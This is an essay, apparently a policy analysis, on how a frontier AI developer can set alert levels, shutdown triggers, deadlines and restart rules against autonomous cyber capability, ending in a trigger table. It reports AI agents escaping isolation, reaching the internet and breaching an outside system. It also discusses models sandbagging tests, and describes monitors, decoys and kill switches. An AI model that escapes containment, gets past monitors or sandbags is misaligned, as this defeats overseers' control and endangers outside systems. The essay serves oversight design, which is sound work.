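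Nobody can estimate a number like the 1 in 500 well. But if the experts are wrong by the same factor about both models, the monitors can still miss only a fifth as many attempts by the second model as by the first. So the comparison is more reliable than either percentage, and it gives the developer a reason to improve its monitoring as its models improve.

Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept, and they would prefer regulators to set it. Their example for AI is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is a total, so competing developers would have to share the 10%.

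They also point out that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so the main thing a developer can vary is the model's ability. For unauthorised cyber activity, a developer can also vary what the model can reach. Cutting the model's network connection protects outside systems however capable the model is, as long as the isolation holds.

### Calculating the alert level

The developer needs an alert level below 40 hours so that it has time to build the safeguards. In this illustration, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4 months, the developer tests every 2 months, the safeguards take 4 months to build, and a test result may be wrong by a factor of 2.

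The calculation works backwards from the threshold:

1. The safeguards take 4 months, which is one doubling, so work must start when the true ability is 40/2 = 20 hours.
2. Ability can grow for 2 months before the next test, by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41. The last safe level at a test is therefore 20/1.41, or about 14 hours.
3. The test might show only half the true ability, so the developer must act on a result of 14/2, or about 7 hours.

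As a single formula,

alert level = threshold / 2^((building time + test interval)/doubling time) / measurement error

which gives 40 / 2^(6/4) / 2, or about 7 hours.

The score can also overstate a model's ability. If a model scores 7 hours but its true ability is 3.5 hours, its successors won't reach 40 hours for another 14 months, and the safeguards will be ready 10 months early. Building them early wastes some money, though they will probably still be useful when needed.

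The assumed doubling time is close to the estimate of about 4.2 months in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a shorter estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024, for tasks that models complete half the time. The alert level is 7.4 hours with a doubling time of 4.2 months and 4.8 hours with 89 days. A cautious developer would use the lower level and recalculate it whenever either organisation publishes a new estimate.

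Building safeguards early makes more difference than testing more often. Testing every month instead of every two months would raise the alert level only from 7 to 8.4 hours, while having the safeguards already built would raise it to 14 hours. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the preparation before the final training run, including modelling the risk, setting the thresholds and predicting which safeguards the model will need.

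The formula assumes steady growth, but ability could jump with a new model. If a model with a true ability of 14 hours had a successor four times as capable, the successor would be at 56 hours before anyone had started on the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using training computation as an early signal and then comparing the new model with a reference model. The developer could therefore run an extra test whenever it trained a model with twice as much computation as the last one it tested.

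### When the test can no longer measure the model

With an error factor of 2, a result of 20 hours could mean a true ability of 40 hours, so the developer has to apply the threshold safeguards once the result reaches 20 hours.

METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Those tasks cover more than cyber attacks, so a purely cyber test might give a different result. Still, a leading developer that adopted this table today would probably find that its best model had passed the alert level, and might be unable to show that the model was below the threshold.

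If a test can't put an upper limit on a model's ability, the developer should treat the model as over the threshold. Extending the trend from earlier models is a weak alternative, because a model that scores 16 hours may actually be at 32 hours. At the assumed rate, its successors would then pass 40 hours less than six weeks later.

Longer tests help, but they take a lot of expert time and are soon out of date. Measuring a model's ability on tasks of around 40 hours with this margin would require test tasks of up to 80 hours. Having three experts each attempt 20 tasks of that length, to establish how long they take, would require 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Doubling the length of the longest task then keeps the test useful for only about four more months. The table therefore needs triggers that work even when nobody knows how capable the model is.

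### Triggers from incidents and broken safeguards

The three US agencies recommend shutdown policies for when an agent does something unintended, when controls fail, and when monitors stop working or someone tampers with them. These events are all easier to observe than the model's maximum ability. The agencies also suggest placing decoys where no agent should go, such as a file of fake passwords that no task requires. If an agent opens the file, the developer knows it has gone outside its limits.

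To grade accident precursors, nuclear regulators need the probability that each remaining barrier would have failed. AI developers rarely know these probabilities, but they can count the remaining barriers. An agent that got out of its test environment but still faced a network filter and a second isolated network had two left. The model that escaped OpenAI's isolation in September 2026 reached the live internet, where only the defences of outside systems remained. A simple rule is to stop only the affected run if at least two barriers remain, and to stop every similar run if fewer remain.

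Monitors won't detect everything, so developers also need staff to report incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. A rise in reports may mean only that the process is working, so the table bases its triggers on how serious an incident was rather than on the number of reports.

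### How quickly must someone act?

OpenAI's published time limits show how specific a deadline can be. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, dates that announcement to November. If every step for one of the most serious alerts took the full time allowed, the model would stop just over an hour after the activity was detected.

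A one-hour deadline would have been short enough in the July Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its newer monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. In the September escape, the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. A deadline should therefore run until the model has stopped, and staff should test the switch in drills.

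A more capable model may need less than 30 hours. Testers can measure how long it takes to get from a practice environment into a practice target, and the developer can set the deadline at a small fraction of that time. If the model takes 40 minutes, two half-hour periods are too long. In that case, the run should stop automatically when the alert sounds, and a person should decide only whether to restart it.

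Under OpenAI's proposed training guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This helps when staff are asleep or overloaded, but the model can still act during that time.

Too many false alarms would also make the deadline unworkable. If monitors check 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000, staff have 10 false alerts to investigate each day, which takes up to 5 hours at half an hour each. If monitors wrongly flag 1 in 100, staff have up to 50 hours of work a day and will probably start dismissing alerts without investigating them properly. The developer should track the false alarm rate alongside the share of escapes that the monitors stop.

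### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it?

One person should be able to order a stop, but restarting should require several people. OpenAI's August arrangement alerts the safety, security and research teams together. This makes it more likely that someone will notice, but each team may assume another is dealing with the alert. The example table gives the decision to a single duty officer, with a named deputy.

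Campos and colleagues would make a "risk owner" responsible for managing each risk, with oversight from the board and an independent audit team that can challenge decisions. In the example, if the duty officer orders a stop, the risk owner can extend it but can't cancel it until the stated conditions are met. Otherwise an executive trying to meet a launch date could reverse the decision within minutes.

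For restarts, the US agencies advise operators to check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to veto it. Their performance reviews would also cover the safety case and any response to an incident. This would give them a personal incentive to read the safety case, although their bonuses may also depend on finishing the model.

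OpenAI's response to the failures of its long-running model illustrates standing down reasonably well. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of long sequences of actions. It then restored only limited access. The developer in the example has to meet similar conditions, but it wrote them down before the incident.

### The completed table

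| Trigger | Action | Deadline | Who acts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert level:** a test result of 7 hours or more | Build the threshold safeguards and test the model every month | Start within 7 days and finish within 4 months | Head of security | Two results in a row are below 7 hours, and outside testers have explained the drop |
| **Threshold:** a test result of 20 hours or more, or one with no upper limit | Allow tool use only if monitors stop at least 99% of staged escapes | The same day | Risk owner | Outside testers show that the true ability is below 40 hours |
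| **Weak control:** monitors stop fewer than 99% of staged escapes | Suspend tool use by every model over the threshold | 24 hours | Risk owner | The monitors pass with a new set of escapes |
| **Minor precursor:** an agent gets past a barrier and at least two remain | Stop the run and save its records | 30 minutes after the alert, unless the duty officer shows that it is false | Duty officer | Engineers have fixed the flaw, and the same escape no longer works |
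| **Major precursor:** an agent gets past a barrier and fewer than two remain | Stop all similar runs and warn the owners of any outside system the agent reached | Stop the runs immediately and warn the owners within 24 hours | Duty officer | Engineers have fixed every similar environment, and the risk owner, head of security and an outside reviewer all agree |
| **Monitor outage** | Pause every run that uses tools | Automatic after 5 minutes | Duty officer confirms the pause | The monitor detects a planted signal, and staff have reviewed the records from the gap |
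| **Unanswered alert** | Pause the affected run | Automatic after 10 minutes | Deputy duty officer takes over | The deputy has investigated the alert |
| **Missing test** | Treat the model as over the threshold | The day the test was due | Risk owner | The developer has a valid result |

Each row has the five parts of a usable action level, and no row requires an estimate of how often a catastrophe would occur. The thresholds still contain judgements about likelihood. For example, someone has decided that a 99% success rate is good enough for a model over the threshold, and a critic could reasonably demand 99.9%.

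Establishing the 99% also takes a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, the monitors would have to stop about 300 staged escapes in a row for the developer to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. If they missed one, the developer would need about 475 attempts in total. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of escape that the testers thought of, so the table also has triggers for real incidents.

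Actions are due at different stages of a model's development and deployment. Similarly, METR's template lists some safeguards as due before development, some before internal use and others before release. Most existing commitments focus on release, but a model that can attack other systems on its own needs monitors in place before anyone tests it with tools.

### How the table can fail

A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The margin in the example covers a model that shows half its true ability. If it showed only a quarter, a result of 7 hours would mean a true ability of 28 hours, and its successors would pass 40 hours about two months before the safeguards were ready. One sign of sandbagging is that the model does better in ordinary work than on tests of similar difficulty. Another is that its score jumps after a little extra training on the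 same kind of task.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set blocking thresholds for this. For example, a developer could discard a test and apply the "missing test" row if, in more than 5% of the tasks, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. A lower figure would be only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

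A saturated test is easier to spot. If the model completes more than half of the longest tasks, the result is only a minimum estimate of its ability. The developer should start writing harder tasks well before then, since experts need months to attempt them.

Developers can also move a threshold to avoid acting on it. The clearest sign is a change shortly before a model would have triggered the old wording, especially if the developer publishes no calculation for the change. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements when it updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and said it would do so cautiously and publicly. Critics accused it of lowering its standards to release models faster. Publishing the change helps, but outsiders also need to know what difference it made, so a developer could report the next model's result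 under both the old and new versions.

If a threshold is vague, a developer can change how it applies the threshold without changing the text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several cyber thresholds depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help, which leaves developers to judge what counts. If a company reaches different verdicts on two models with similar test results, it should have to explain why.

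A trigger may look adequate in the table even though nobody is responsible for acting on it. The easiest way to find such a trigger is an unannounced drill, in which someone sets off an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and records who answers, how soon, and whether the run stops. The developer should also check the table after every reorganisation, because a job title in the fourth column may no longer belong to anyone.

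### The default when evidence is missing

The example table treats the model as over the threshold if a test is late, invalid or unable to measure the model. The military's software standard treats unfinished safety work in a similar way. Without such a rule, people who want to run the model could avoid a bad result by not testing for one.

A test result from an earlier version of the model should also count as missing. Digital Watch relays reports that OpenAI ran some safety checks on earlier versions of models instead of the released ones. Further training can add abilities, so an old result may understate what the released model can do even if the testers made no mistakes.

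OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports a similar default, arguing that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Raj reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This should stop a job that has no safety case, but it doesn't guarantee that the safety case is good. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case.

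The default can be expensive. OpenAI's pause after the September escape lasted 11 days. If a similar pause cost a developer $100 million and a Class 4 incident would do $1 billion of damage, the pause would be worth the money only if it had at least a 10% chance of preventing one, and few pauses would. But this calculation leaves out deaths, and the developer pays for the pause while other people would suffer most of the damage.

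Delay also harms defenders. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the skills an attacker uses to find a flaw also help a defender fix it. A company that stops all work on a model may hold back repairs to software that criminals are already attacking.

A narrower default avoids much of this cost. The default in the example stops only training runs that use tools, so the developer can continue training without tools. It can also prioritize the tests needed to lift the restriction. If this reduced the cost from $100 million to $5 million, the restriction would need only a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a $1 billion incident to justify its cost.

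The developer may still need exceptions, such as letting a model help repair a flaw that attackers are using. The risk owner could allow one for up to 14 days, with a published reason and a person watching the run throughout. If the test is still missing after 14 days, the run should automatically stop again.
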